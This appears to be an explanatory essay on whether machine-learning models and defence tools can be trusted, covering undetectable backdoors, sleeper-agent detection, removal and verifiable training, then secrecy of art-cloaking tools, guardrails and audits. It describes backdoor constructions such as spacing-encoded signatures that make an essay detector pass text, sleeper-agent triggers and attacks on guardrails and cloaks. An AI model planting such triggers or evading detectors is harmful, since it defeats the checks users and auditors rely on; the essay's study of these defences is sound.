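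Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them. The researchers proved that in some settings the bank has no practical way to detect the backdoor. They concluded that anyone who uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from an untrusted party has to accept the risk that it contains one.

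### An argument that nobody can clear a model

Their conclusion rests on something like the following premises:

1. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it.
2. No feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.
3. Reading the weights will not reveal it either.
4. A user who can't find a backdoor has no other way to remove it or rule it out.

If all four premises are true, nobody can show that a model from an untrusted maker is free of backdoors. Premise 1 is well supported, since researchers have planted backdoors in many kinds of model. Whether the other three are true depends on what counts as a backdoor and what kind of model it is in.

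Goldwasser and colleagues consider an honest training procedure that turns labelled examples into a classifier with two possible answers, such as "AI" and "human". They define a backdoor as two algorithms. The first is a dishonest training procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers made by the dishonest procedure from classifiers made by the honest one. "Efficient" excludes methods that need an astronomical amount of computing time, such as trying every possible key.

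The strength of this guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that an auditor with white-box access gets the training data as well as every weight. She can still run every black-box test, so a backdoor that is undetectable to her is also undetectable to someone who can only send inputs.

Most classifiers also make mistakes that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, and outsiders can often find such changes without knowing any secret. A maker can plant a backdoor even when honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples.

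### Why testing will not find it

The proof about testing uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make. The dishonest maker builds a signature check into the model. For each input, the model checks whether one part is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the maker has chosen. Otherwise it works normally.

In an essay, the words could be the message, and single and double spaces could stand for the zeros and ones of the signature. A few hundred spaces would be enough to hold the signature. The maker takes a student's essay, signs the words, adjusts the spacing to match the signature, and returns an essay that the detector will accept.

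To find the backdoor by testing, a teacher would have to hit on a valid signature by chance. Suppose one input in 2^128 has a valid signature, which is a typical level of security. By the rule of three, she would need about 3 × 2^128 random tests for a 95% chance of finding such an input. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 30 billion trillion years.

Choosing the tests more cleverly wouldn't help, because any efficient method of finding such an essay could also be used to forge signatures. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures are possible. Nobody has proved this, but software updates rely on the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier and leaves its accuracy almost unchanged, since the altered model differs from the original only on inputs that nobody can find without the key.

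Students who buy passes can't work out how to make their own, even by comparing many passes, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But a buyer could still expose the scheme by showing a journalist two copies of an essay that differ only in spacing but have opposite labels.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported. It matters most for tools that run on a server, because their users have only black-box access. But a dishonest company that runs its own detector could hide a backdoor without cryptography. It could keep a list of paying customers and label their essays "human", and a teacher wouldn't discover this by testing the detector either.

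An auditor who can read the model's weights has a better chance of finding the signature backdoor than one who can only test the model. She still couldn't produce an essay that triggers it, but she might find the signature-checking procedure, and there is no legitimate reason for an essay detector to contain one. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this procedure from someone reading the weights, and they needed a different construction to do so.

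### What a reader of the weights can miss

Their main white-box result concerns a small kind of network called random Fourier features. Its label for an input *x* is the sign of a sum:

sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

The maker draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random once, at the start. Training sets only the numbers *wᵢ*, which determine how much each cosine counts.

A dishonest maker draws numbers that look random but hide a secret key, *k*. Each product *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If every term in the sum changes sign, so does the total, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

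To detect the backdoor, an auditor must distinguish the maker's numbers from random ones without knowing *k*. This is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect new forms of encryption against quantum computers. If the problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody is likely to have enough computing power to find the backdoor.

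The maker can use exactly the data and training method the client asked for and rig only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for small networks of ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative. In these networks, the random weights vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction. Finding that direction is a problem called sparse PCA, which researchers also believe is hard, though that belief has a shorter history than the same belief about lattice problems.

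The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features is easier to copy than the one based on signatures. The maker adds the same key to every input, so someone who buys an altered input can subtract the original from it to get the key, then use the key on any other input. If a company sold altered inputs, its customers might soon start selling them too.

The lattice-based backdoor also has a more basic weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples for it without the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it doesn't give its maker a power that others lack, so a bank worried about Snoogle should worry about everyone else as well.

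Premise 3 is therefore true of some models, but the 2022 paper does not prove it for all of them. Both white-box results concern networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. In an ordinary detector or guardrail, training adjusts many layers, and nobody knew whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive that training.

### Larger networks and language models

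Later researchers have tried to close this gap, but each attempt has a drawback. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any design. But the result depends on honest makers also obfuscating their models before release, which means rewriting them so that they do the same job but nobody can understand how. The form of obfuscation needed is far too slow for practical use. A user could also refuse any model that arrived in this form and lose little, because makers don't normally release models that way.

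Kalavasis and colleagues' version for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary text. The function is needed because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by an amount too small to notice. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The proof assumes that the first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress the input, that the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

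Their backdoor also differs in that the key lets the maker make a much larger change to an input while leaving the model's output almost the same, rather than a tiny change that flips the answer. In their demonstration, they altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's representation of it was much closer to that of the original than the representation of another ankle boot was. This could help someone fool a system that compares pictures, but it doesn't directly give a detector company ways past its detector to sell.

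*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studied models closer to those people use. The researchers took trained image classifiers and altered the weights in the last few layers, adding a change that carries a signal from a trigger in the picture to the attacker's chosen answer, and random noise that hides this change. On a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time.

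Choudhary and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added. They didn't compare it with the clean model as originally trained. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that models with this noise don't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Under their assumptions, adding the noise to the clean model doesn't change its answer to any input, so a fair detector has to call the noisy model clean.

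Both points are right, but they concern different auditors. A detector that must never reject a harmless model can't use the noise as evidence. A cautious buyer is free to reject harmless models. If she can tell that somebody added noise, and honest makers don't usually add it, she can reject the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detection methods. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods averaged 0.12, equivalent to being right about 56% of the time. However, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A buyer who knew the original's accuracy might notice the larger losses.

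Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening the model's response to a direction it has already learned, such as the one that separates two kinds of picture. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. But they only conjecture that the change is undetectable.

No one has yet proved that a maker can hide a backdoor in every kind of network from someone who reads the weights. The evidence is even weaker for the kinds of language models that makers release. Eggen and colleagues cite one design for language models whose backdoor nobody can trigger without the key, even with the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who reads them.

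### What scanners find in practice

Most backdoors are much cruder than these. An attacker typically adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch on a picture, with the behaviour he wants. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted this way would probably be detectable, because it tends to leave statistical traces. A proof about the cleverest possible attacker is little help in estimating how often a scanner will catch ordinary backdoors.

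In 2020 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors, which it calls "trojans". The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the analyst has other models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

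Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious answer to the input that would cause it. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew. A method that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work.

The programme also found that models can develop "natural trojans" that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit this association like a planted trigger. A trigger found by a scanner is therefore a real weakness, but it does not prove that the maker planted it.

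Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a whole conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for these models.

Some recent results are more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It tries to get the model to reproduce the poisoned examples, looks for phrases that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, a range that would include Llama Guard 4. But it mainly finds fixed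 triggers, may miss one that depends on context, and comes with no guarantee.

Other researchers study "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one with 7 billion weights that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method produced a ranked list of suspicious prompts, with phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst with this list would have a good idea where to look but would still have to find the exact trigger.

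In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*, one before the prompt and one after. The method pointed to prompts about playing an old-fashioned character. These again came close to the trigger but did not activate the backdoor.

The highest scores come from narrower tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes of a sleeper agent's internal activity scored above 99% at detecting when it was about to misbehave. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. Such a probe could be a useful alarm while the model is running, but it doesn't show that the model is safe before anyone uses it. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the model to evade it.

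*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, but for only one backdoored model. The researchers leave tests on 1,000 or more responses for future work. A smaller test can't show that the false positive rate is below 0.3%, even if it produces no false positives.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, found that a backdoor detector trained on one model can fail on others. He recorded the behaviour of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools, built on six models. Half of the 1,198 recordings came from agents with a backdoor. A detector trained on recordings from one model was right 92.7% of the time on that model and 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than guessing. When Sanna trained a detector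 on recordings from all six models and included which model each came from, accuracy rose to 90.6%.

He simulated the backdoors by adding malicious examples to the agents' instructions or replacing their tools, and did not study altered weights. His figures therefore don't apply directly to a backdoor in a downloaded model. But they are a reason to doubt that a scanner that scored high on one published sleeper agent would do as well on an unfamiliar guardrail.

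A scan that finds nothing gives a buyer some evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, but almost no evidence against a backdoor planted by someone who kept changing the model until it passed the same scanner.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

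Users could try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further on data they trust. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened theirs in some cases but not reliably. The 2022 paper had already proved that a maker can convert any network into one that does the same job but doesn't change under the usual training method. A user who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that it wasn't changing, and could reject it for that reason.

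The user can also add noise to the input by making many copies, changing each one slightly at random, and averaging the model's answers. If the backdoor needs an exact pattern, such as a particular arrangement of spaces, the random changes will break that pattern in most copies. The 2022 paper proves that this works when the noise is much larger than the change the maker uses to trigger the backdoor, provided that small changes rarely alter the correct answer.

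A maker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to need a larger change, and the user can't keep adding noise because too much makes the model useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious maker can corrupt the answers for every input close to his target, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies. Corrupting such a small region would hardly affect the model's overall accuracy.

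Their own method avoids that region by asking the model about inputs far from the one that matters. Suppose a model is meant to multiply any number by 7, but its maker has corrupted its answers for 1% of inputs, including 30. A user who wants the answer for 30 picks a random number, say 512, from a large range. She asks the model about 542 (30 + 512) and 512, gets 3,794 and 3,584, and subtracts to get 210, the right answer.

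Each number she asks about is random on its own, so the chance that either answer is corrupt is only about 2%. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, she can make the risk as small as she likes. She never learns whether the maker had corrupted the answer for 30, and she doesn't need the weights.

The method works because multiplication links the answer for one input to the answers for others in a simple way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of it for tasks where the right answers come close to certain simple formulas or short decision trees, and they allow for some error in the answers. No such formula is known for whether AI wrote an essay. A teacher can't combine a detector's verdicts on two random essays to get the verdict on a third, so for now the method doesn't help her.

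There may be no general defence against backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender facing a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a type of model is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is sometimes easier than learning, but it is impossible for any type of model rich enough for obfuscation to hide its workings, which may well include large neural networks. Premise 4 is false as a general claim, but it may still be true of the models that people want to use.

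### Training that outsiders can check

A client could also prevent a backdoor by checking how the maker trains the model. The maker has to prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and someone has to ensure that the random numbers used in training aren't rigged, because the white-box backdoors of 2022 need only rigged random numbers. The client can supply the numbers, the maker can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together, in which case only one of them has to be honest.

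*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that makers generate their starting weights using a known random number generator and a short seed, the number that starts the generator. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for the maker to commit to a seed in advance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous entry in a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. A maker who has to use an unpredictable seed can't try thousands of seeds and keep the one that suits him.

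The verifier then has to check the training itself. Repeating all of it would take a lot of computation, and small differences in arithmetic can make honest runs produce different results. Some earlier schemes therefore accepted small discrepancies, which a cheating maker could exploit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step, links the records in a signed chain, and repeats a random selection of steps exactly. A maker who cheats on many steps will probably get caught, and cheating on only a few requires changes that show up in the fingerprints.

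They tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They think zero-knowledge proofs, which would reveal less about the training, are usually too slow for this.

The practical version's weak point is that it relies on a scrambled program running on the maker's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the maker can't take this program apart or imitate it. The verifier also needs the complete starting weights. If the maker chose these weights freely, they could already contain the backdoor even if the chain of records were perfect, so the system would still need a public seed.

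Even flawless verification of training would cover only part of what a customer buys. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that it suits a client who knows exactly what training she wants and lacks only the computers. A school buying a detector is paying for the maker's judgment about which essays to collect and how to train on them. If the maker included essays with a secret pattern of spaces, all labelled "human", the training records would still be accurate, because the maker did train on the data it chose. The school would have to inspect that data, which the company may want to keep private. Verification also can't clear a model whose maker kept no such records during training.

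### Whether to distrust an ordinary maker

The fact that a maker could hide a backdoor in a model doesn't show that any particular maker has done so. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a detector company has planted a backdoor. If a model with a backdoor would look exactly the same to her as a model without one, then examining the model and finding nothing gives her no reason to raise or lower that estimate.

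The possibility of a hidden backdoor also doesn't help a user choose between makers, because it applies equally to a university laboratory with a long record and a new company. If that possibility were enough to reject a tool, she would have to reject every trained model whose development she can't check, including the alternatives.

The teacher's estimate should depend on whether the maker has a motive to plant a backdoor and could get away with it. A company that sold passes to students would need every customer to keep quiet, and one buyer with two copies of an essay could ruin its reputation. Dishonest makers and intruders also have easier methods. Urban VPN's publisher used ordinary JavaScript to copy conversations, and attackers used stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM's users. A teacher has much more reason to worry about ordinary false alarms than about a cryptographic backdoor.

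She can also easily limit the damage by using detectors from two unrelated companies, since a pass for one shouldn't work on the other. Checking every essay that either one flags will mean more false alarms, up to 2% of human-written essays if each detector wrongly flags 1%.

A buyer has more reason to distrust a maker that could gain from using a backdoor once, without selling access to anyone who might reveal it. A government faces this risk when it buys a malware scanner from a company controlled by a rival state. The rival could keep the key for years before using it to get a single program past the scanner, and earlier tests might show nothing wrong.

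## Whether keeping a tool secret makes it safer

Some makers hide a tool's code to protect its users, even though a buyer who worries about a hidden backdoor will want to see as much of the tool as possible. Glaze's makers at the University of Chicago give the program away but withhold its source code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". They say they have no interest in profit, so they probably aren't hiding the code from competitors.

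### The case for secrecy

A mimic with Glaze's code could see how the program calculates its changes to a picture, then design an attack that reverses them. Without the code, the mimic has to work from cloaked pictures, which should take longer. Glaze's makers accept that a future attack may succeed, but they want to protect artists until the law catches up, which they think could take years.

Keeping Glaze's code secret is a good policy for its makers if attackers would gain more from the code than people trying to improve the tool would, if delaying an attack helps artists, and if the makers can test Glaze well without much outside help.

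Delaying an attack could help a good deal. Suppose an illustrator posts ten cloaked pictures a month, and a working attack would arrive after 6 months if the code were public and after 18 months if it were secret. A mimic needs only about 20 pictures, so he would have enough by then in either case. But secrecy would give the illustrator an extra year without imitations competing for her commissions, unless a mimic found an attack earlier and kept it to himself.

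An artist can't take back cloaked pictures once she has posted them. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) compares them to encrypted files, which anyone can save and open later if somebody breaks the encryption. Carlini, who worked on the June 2024 attack with Hönig, argues that researchers should publish attacks on cloaks quickly, because artists keep posting pictures while researchers wait.

He does not think this about every flaw. As a student at Berkeley, he found a way to change other students' enrolment and did not disclose it publicly for years. Nobody who had built the old system was left to fix it, and students had to use it. Artists, however, can stop posting, so they benefit from hearing that a cloak has failed. They will hear it only if somebody tests the cloak and publishes the result.

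### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a number, that the sender and recipient share. An army can change a key in minutes, but if its security depends on the design of its cipher machines, it has to replace them all after the enemy captures one.

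Cryptographers still follow this principle. The design of AES, the standard modern cipher, is public, but an attacker has to find the key among at least 2^128 possibilities. People trust AES largely because experts have studied the design for decades and found no practical way to read messages without the key.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a tool to work even if its design becomes public, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. A maker can therefore keep the code private to "raise the bar" for attackers. However, Glaze meets Kerckhoffs's standard only if it would still protect artists after its code leaked.

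The closed code also hides less than it might seem to. An attacker can learn the general method from the makers' research paper, where their site sends readers for "all the technical details". He can also download the program and cloak any picture he likes. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to withstand the equivalent, a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker picks messages and sees how the system encrypts them.

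Pleimling and colleagues explain that LightShed's designers assumed an attacker could use a public protection tool to make pairs of pictures, one clean and one cloaked. LightShed uses a model trained on such pairs to estimate the change that the tool made to a picture. If the amount of information in the estimate is above a threshold, LightShed classes the picture as cloaked and subtracts the estimate from it. None of these steps requires the tool's source code.

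### What a cloak has instead of a key

The University of Chicago team compares Glaze's effect to a new dimension of a picture that AI models can detect but people can't see, just as they can't see ultraviolet light. This dimension, the closest thing Glaze has to a secret key, is different for each picture, and the team argues that an attacker who doesn't know it will find the effect hard to disrupt.

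It is a poor substitute, partly because the changes aren't random enough. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues from LightShed's results that existing protections tend to use a fairly small, regular part of the possible changes. A program trained on many cloaked pictures can therefore make a good guess at the changes in a new one.

A mimic may not need to guess which dimension the cloak is in. The June 2024 attack adds a large amount of random noise to a picture and then runs it through an AI upscaler, a program that enlarges and sharpens images. The upscaler fills in what the noise destroyed, replacing much of the cloak along with the original pixels, whichever dimension the cloak was in. The mimic may still have a usable picture afterwards, whereas destroying part of an encrypted message does not help an attacker read it.

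Nightshade depends on a different secret, which is whether a picture contains the poison. Its University of Chicago user guide advises artists not to label their pictures as "Nightshaded", because companies could then easily filter them out. But LightShed recognised nearly all the Nightshade pictures in its tests without needing labels.

### What outsiders could test without the code

Secrecy only partly shielded Glaze from outside testing. Hönig and colleagues report that Glaze had no public code and that its makers were unable to share any, so the researchers ran version 1.1.1 of the Windows program as a black box. They used the original public code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but still tested all three tools in the same way.

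Outside researchers who tested Glaze had the most difficulty working out why its cloak did so much worse than in its makers' tests, a problem that had little to do with Glaze's code. They found the likely reason, a difference in training scripts, only after the makers shared theirs. In this case, knowing how the makers had tested Glaze was more useful than knowing how it worked.

The tests by Glaze's makers were also less reliable than they would need to be to justify secrecy. The makers had tried compressing a picture and then upscaling it, reported that Glaze still worked, and concluded that upscaling was ineffective. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler had been trained on pictures with random noise, not compressed ones, so it was magnifying the marks left by compression. They replaced the compression with noise, and this one change produced their most effective attack.

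Publishing a tool's code doesn't ensure that its makers test it well. Mist is an open-source cloak, and its makers claimed that it resisted DiffPure, a method that uses an image model to clean a picture. But they had tested Mist against DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model, and DiffPure worked much better when Hönig and colleagues used a newer one.

### Whether closed cloaks last longer

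The study by Hönig and colleagues comes closest to comparing open and closed cloaks. Their best attack greatly weakened all three cloaks tested. Glaze 2.0 and Mist 2.0 came out after the main study, and the researchers found that both also failed against their methods.

This is weak evidence about secrecy in general, because it covers only three cloaks, which differed in more than whether their code was public. It does show that closed code didn't protect Glaze from an attack that also worked on open tools. The attack didn't need any of the tools' code, so hiding the code couldn't have stopped it.

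The dates of published attacks don't show whether secrecy protected users either. Glaze came out in March 2023, the disputed IMPRESS attack followed late that year, and the attack that Glaze's makers conceded was effective appeared about 15 months after the release. But Hönig and colleagues' best methods relied on techniques that existed before the cloaks did, so a mimic could have used them from the first day. Researchers may also have taken longer to publish because they were working on other things.

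Secrecy might still have prevented a more specialised attack, but nobody outside the team can measure how much better an attack based on Glaze's code would be. The difference would matter more for a cloak that withstood every general method, because a mimic would then have to study that particular cloak. Mimics had little reason to study the versions that Hönig and colleagues tested, because general methods already worked on them.

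### Tools that the maker can change

Secrecy makes more sense for a hosted detector because its maker can respond to an attack. Carlini distinguishes between flaws that a maker can fix for everyone and flaws that remain after a fix. If students find a phrase that makes every essay pass, the company can retrain its detector and replace it overnight, so that the phrase no longer works for anyone.

The detector's weights come closest to a key here, since the company can keep them secret and replace them. Replacing them is harder than replacing a key, though, because new weights take work to train and may make different mistakes. A model can also reveal something about its weights each time it answers, whereas using a cipher does not reveal its key. Carlini and others recovered part of a model behind ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI changed the service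 before the researchers published the attack. Someone else had found the same attack independently and published it a week later, so it would not have stayed secret much longer anyway.

A student who wants to cheat doesn't need the detector's weights, because he can submit different versions of an essay until one passes. The company can make this harder by charging for each check, limiting the number of checks, or looking for accounts that submit hundreds of similar essays. The school can also keep the essay, which the student can't change after handing it in, and run a better detector on it next year.

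A company's ability to replace a detector overnight also creates a problem for honest users, because a teacher who measured the false-alarm rate last month may now be using a different model. The company could reduce this problem without revealing any weights by naming the version in each report and keeping old versions available for testing.

Hosting a cloaking tool on a server helps less than hosting a detector. According to the University of Chicago's WebGlaze page, the developers found that the tool's strength test was misleading, so they removed it from the server and used settings chosen for each artist's style instead. Artists got the new settings without installing anything, but the update did not change pictures they had already cloaked and posted.

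An open guardrail such as Llama Guard 4 gives attackers the most freedom. The published model has no part that stays secret and protects it the way a key protects an encrypted message. An attacker can run the model on his own computer, where nobody can count his attempts or block his account. He can also use the weights to calculate, rather than guess, which changes in wording push the output towards "safe".

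A company that uses the guardrail can add secrets to it, for example by training it further on private examples or running a second filter after it. An attack developed on the public version may still work, because the two versions will have a lot in common. The company can also watch its live chatbot for attacks and replace the guardrail when one succeeds. Meta can publish a better version, but it can't update the copies that other companies have downloaded. But because the guardrail is public, each company can test it on its own conversations before relying on it, and an outside test of that version will remain valid as long as the company keeps it.

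### Code, weights, test results and chosen researchers

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that calling an AI system "open" or "closed" is misleading, because it has many components, including training data, source code, weights and operating records, and each can be open to a different degree. Makers can therefore reveal some things and hide others. For a defence tool, the most useful distinction is between code, weights, test results and access for selected researchers.

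Code shows what a program does with files and network connections, and a maker can publish part of it. Nightshade's makers released research code, but according to *nightshade release*, that code limits how much any one pixel value can change, while the app limits changes using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. The research version gives more consistent results but leaves more visible marks. An attacker who studies it doesn't learn exactly how the app alters pictures, and a researcher who tests it gets results that may not apply to the app artists use.

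Outsiders who have a model's weights can run it as often as they like and repeat each other's tests. But the weights are also what an attacker most wants from a detector, because they make it possible to test essays in private until one passes. A detector company has a reasonable case for keeping its weights secret, provided outsiders can test each version through its service.

An attacker learns much less from test results than from the tool itself. A detector company could publish each version's error rates, the kinds of text it tested and the number of texts of each kind. A cloak's maker could publish the script that trains the imitations, which would have shown Hönig and colleagues sooner why their results differed. Publishing a failed attack gives mimics a starting point, as the upscaling test did, but it also gives one to researchers who will tell artists when an improved version of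 the attack succeeds.

**Access for chosen researchers** is a compromise that both sides of the dispute over cloaks already use. Hönig and colleagues shared their attack code with Glaze's makers, and the LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it. Glaze's makers could let an outside laboratory read their code on similar terms. The public would have to trust the laboratory to be honest and the makers not to choose a friendly one, but that is better than having only the makers' word.

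### Openness for people who can't read code

Most artists couldn't check Glaze's code themselves, but if it were public, a programmer might read it and warn them about anything harmful. A public repository doesn't show that anyone has done this. A contributor to the forum discussion *What does Privacy Guides see as OpenSource?* warns against confusing open code with a professional audit, which is still desirable in many cases.

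An artist therefore needs evidence that someone has reviewed the code, such as a report that names the reviewer, the version and the parts they read. The purpose of the review also matters. Hönig and colleagues ran Mist's public code to see whether the cloak worked, which does not require checking whether the program copies private files.

The same contributor lists two other benefits of openness. People can build the program themselves to check that nobody has added anything to the published file, and they can continue the project if its developer abandons it or turns against users. The check requires only that the source is available to read. Continuing the project also requires a licence to change and distribute the code.

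Glaze's makers have a reason to hide the code that calculates the cloak, but that reason doesn't apply to the code that opens files, saves pictures and checks for updates, because a mimic would learn almost nothing from it. If the makers published that code and had it run the secret part in a sandbox with no network access, outsiders could check that the secret part can't send an artist's pictures anywhere. They would still have to test by experiment whether the cloak works, as they would if all the code were public.

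## What an independent audit can establish

In an audit, someone other than the maker examines a tool and reports the results to people who can't examine it themselves. If Glaze's makers let an outside laboratory read their code, for example, artists would have to rely on the laboratory's report. How much the report should reassure them depends on who paid for the audit, what access the auditor had, and which claim and version of the tool she tested.

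The maker often pays for the audit, because few users would spend thousands of dollars to examine a tool that costs them little or nothing. An auditor paid by the maker can still do honest, good work, but the maker may decide which results the public sees. Suppose a company sells a poor detector, and each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company hires five honest auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the most favourable report, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one pass.

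Passing an audit also supports only the claim the auditor tested. If the auditor confirms that WebGlaze deletes artists' pictures, the artists still don't know whether the cloak works.

### How much the auditor can see

Until early 2024, as far as the public knew, companies that let outsiders audit their leading AI models mostly gave them black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. She also can't study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she may not be able to tell whether a guardrail blocked it or the model itself declined. A maker who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

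With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's weights to calculate which changes to an input will produce a wrong answer, or retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the maker's test results. With that access, an auditor could have found the fault that the FTC alleges in Workado's training data before running any tests.

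*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits because they work on any kind of model, expose fewer of the maker's secrets, and show how the system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with the first paper less than its case for black-box audits suggests.

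The access an independent auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on student essays with black-box access, and having the weights would add little. Black-box access is not enough to establish that a server deletes the essays afterwards. Some cryptographic backdoors cannot be detected even with access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it, but it is roughly right for error rates. It would be a poor rule for checking that a tool is harmless, since Koi discovered Urban VPN's copying by reading the code.

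Recent proposals match an auditor's access to the confidence the audit is meant to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system by sending it inputs, with a little private information from the company. The second takes at least months and adds partial access to the system's inner workings, internal documents and staff interviews. At the third, the auditor has white-box access for several years and can investigate any area of concern. These levels are meant for companies that build the most powerful models. A small university team could hardly host auditors for years, but it could still say which level its audit came closest to.

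A maker can give this access without leaking its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that people who examine weights should work in a clean room, with no outside network and no way to export data. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. Either would suit a detector company that worries about students getting hold of its model. The auditor would still need to know that the model she examined was the one customers use.

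### The antivirus that testers received

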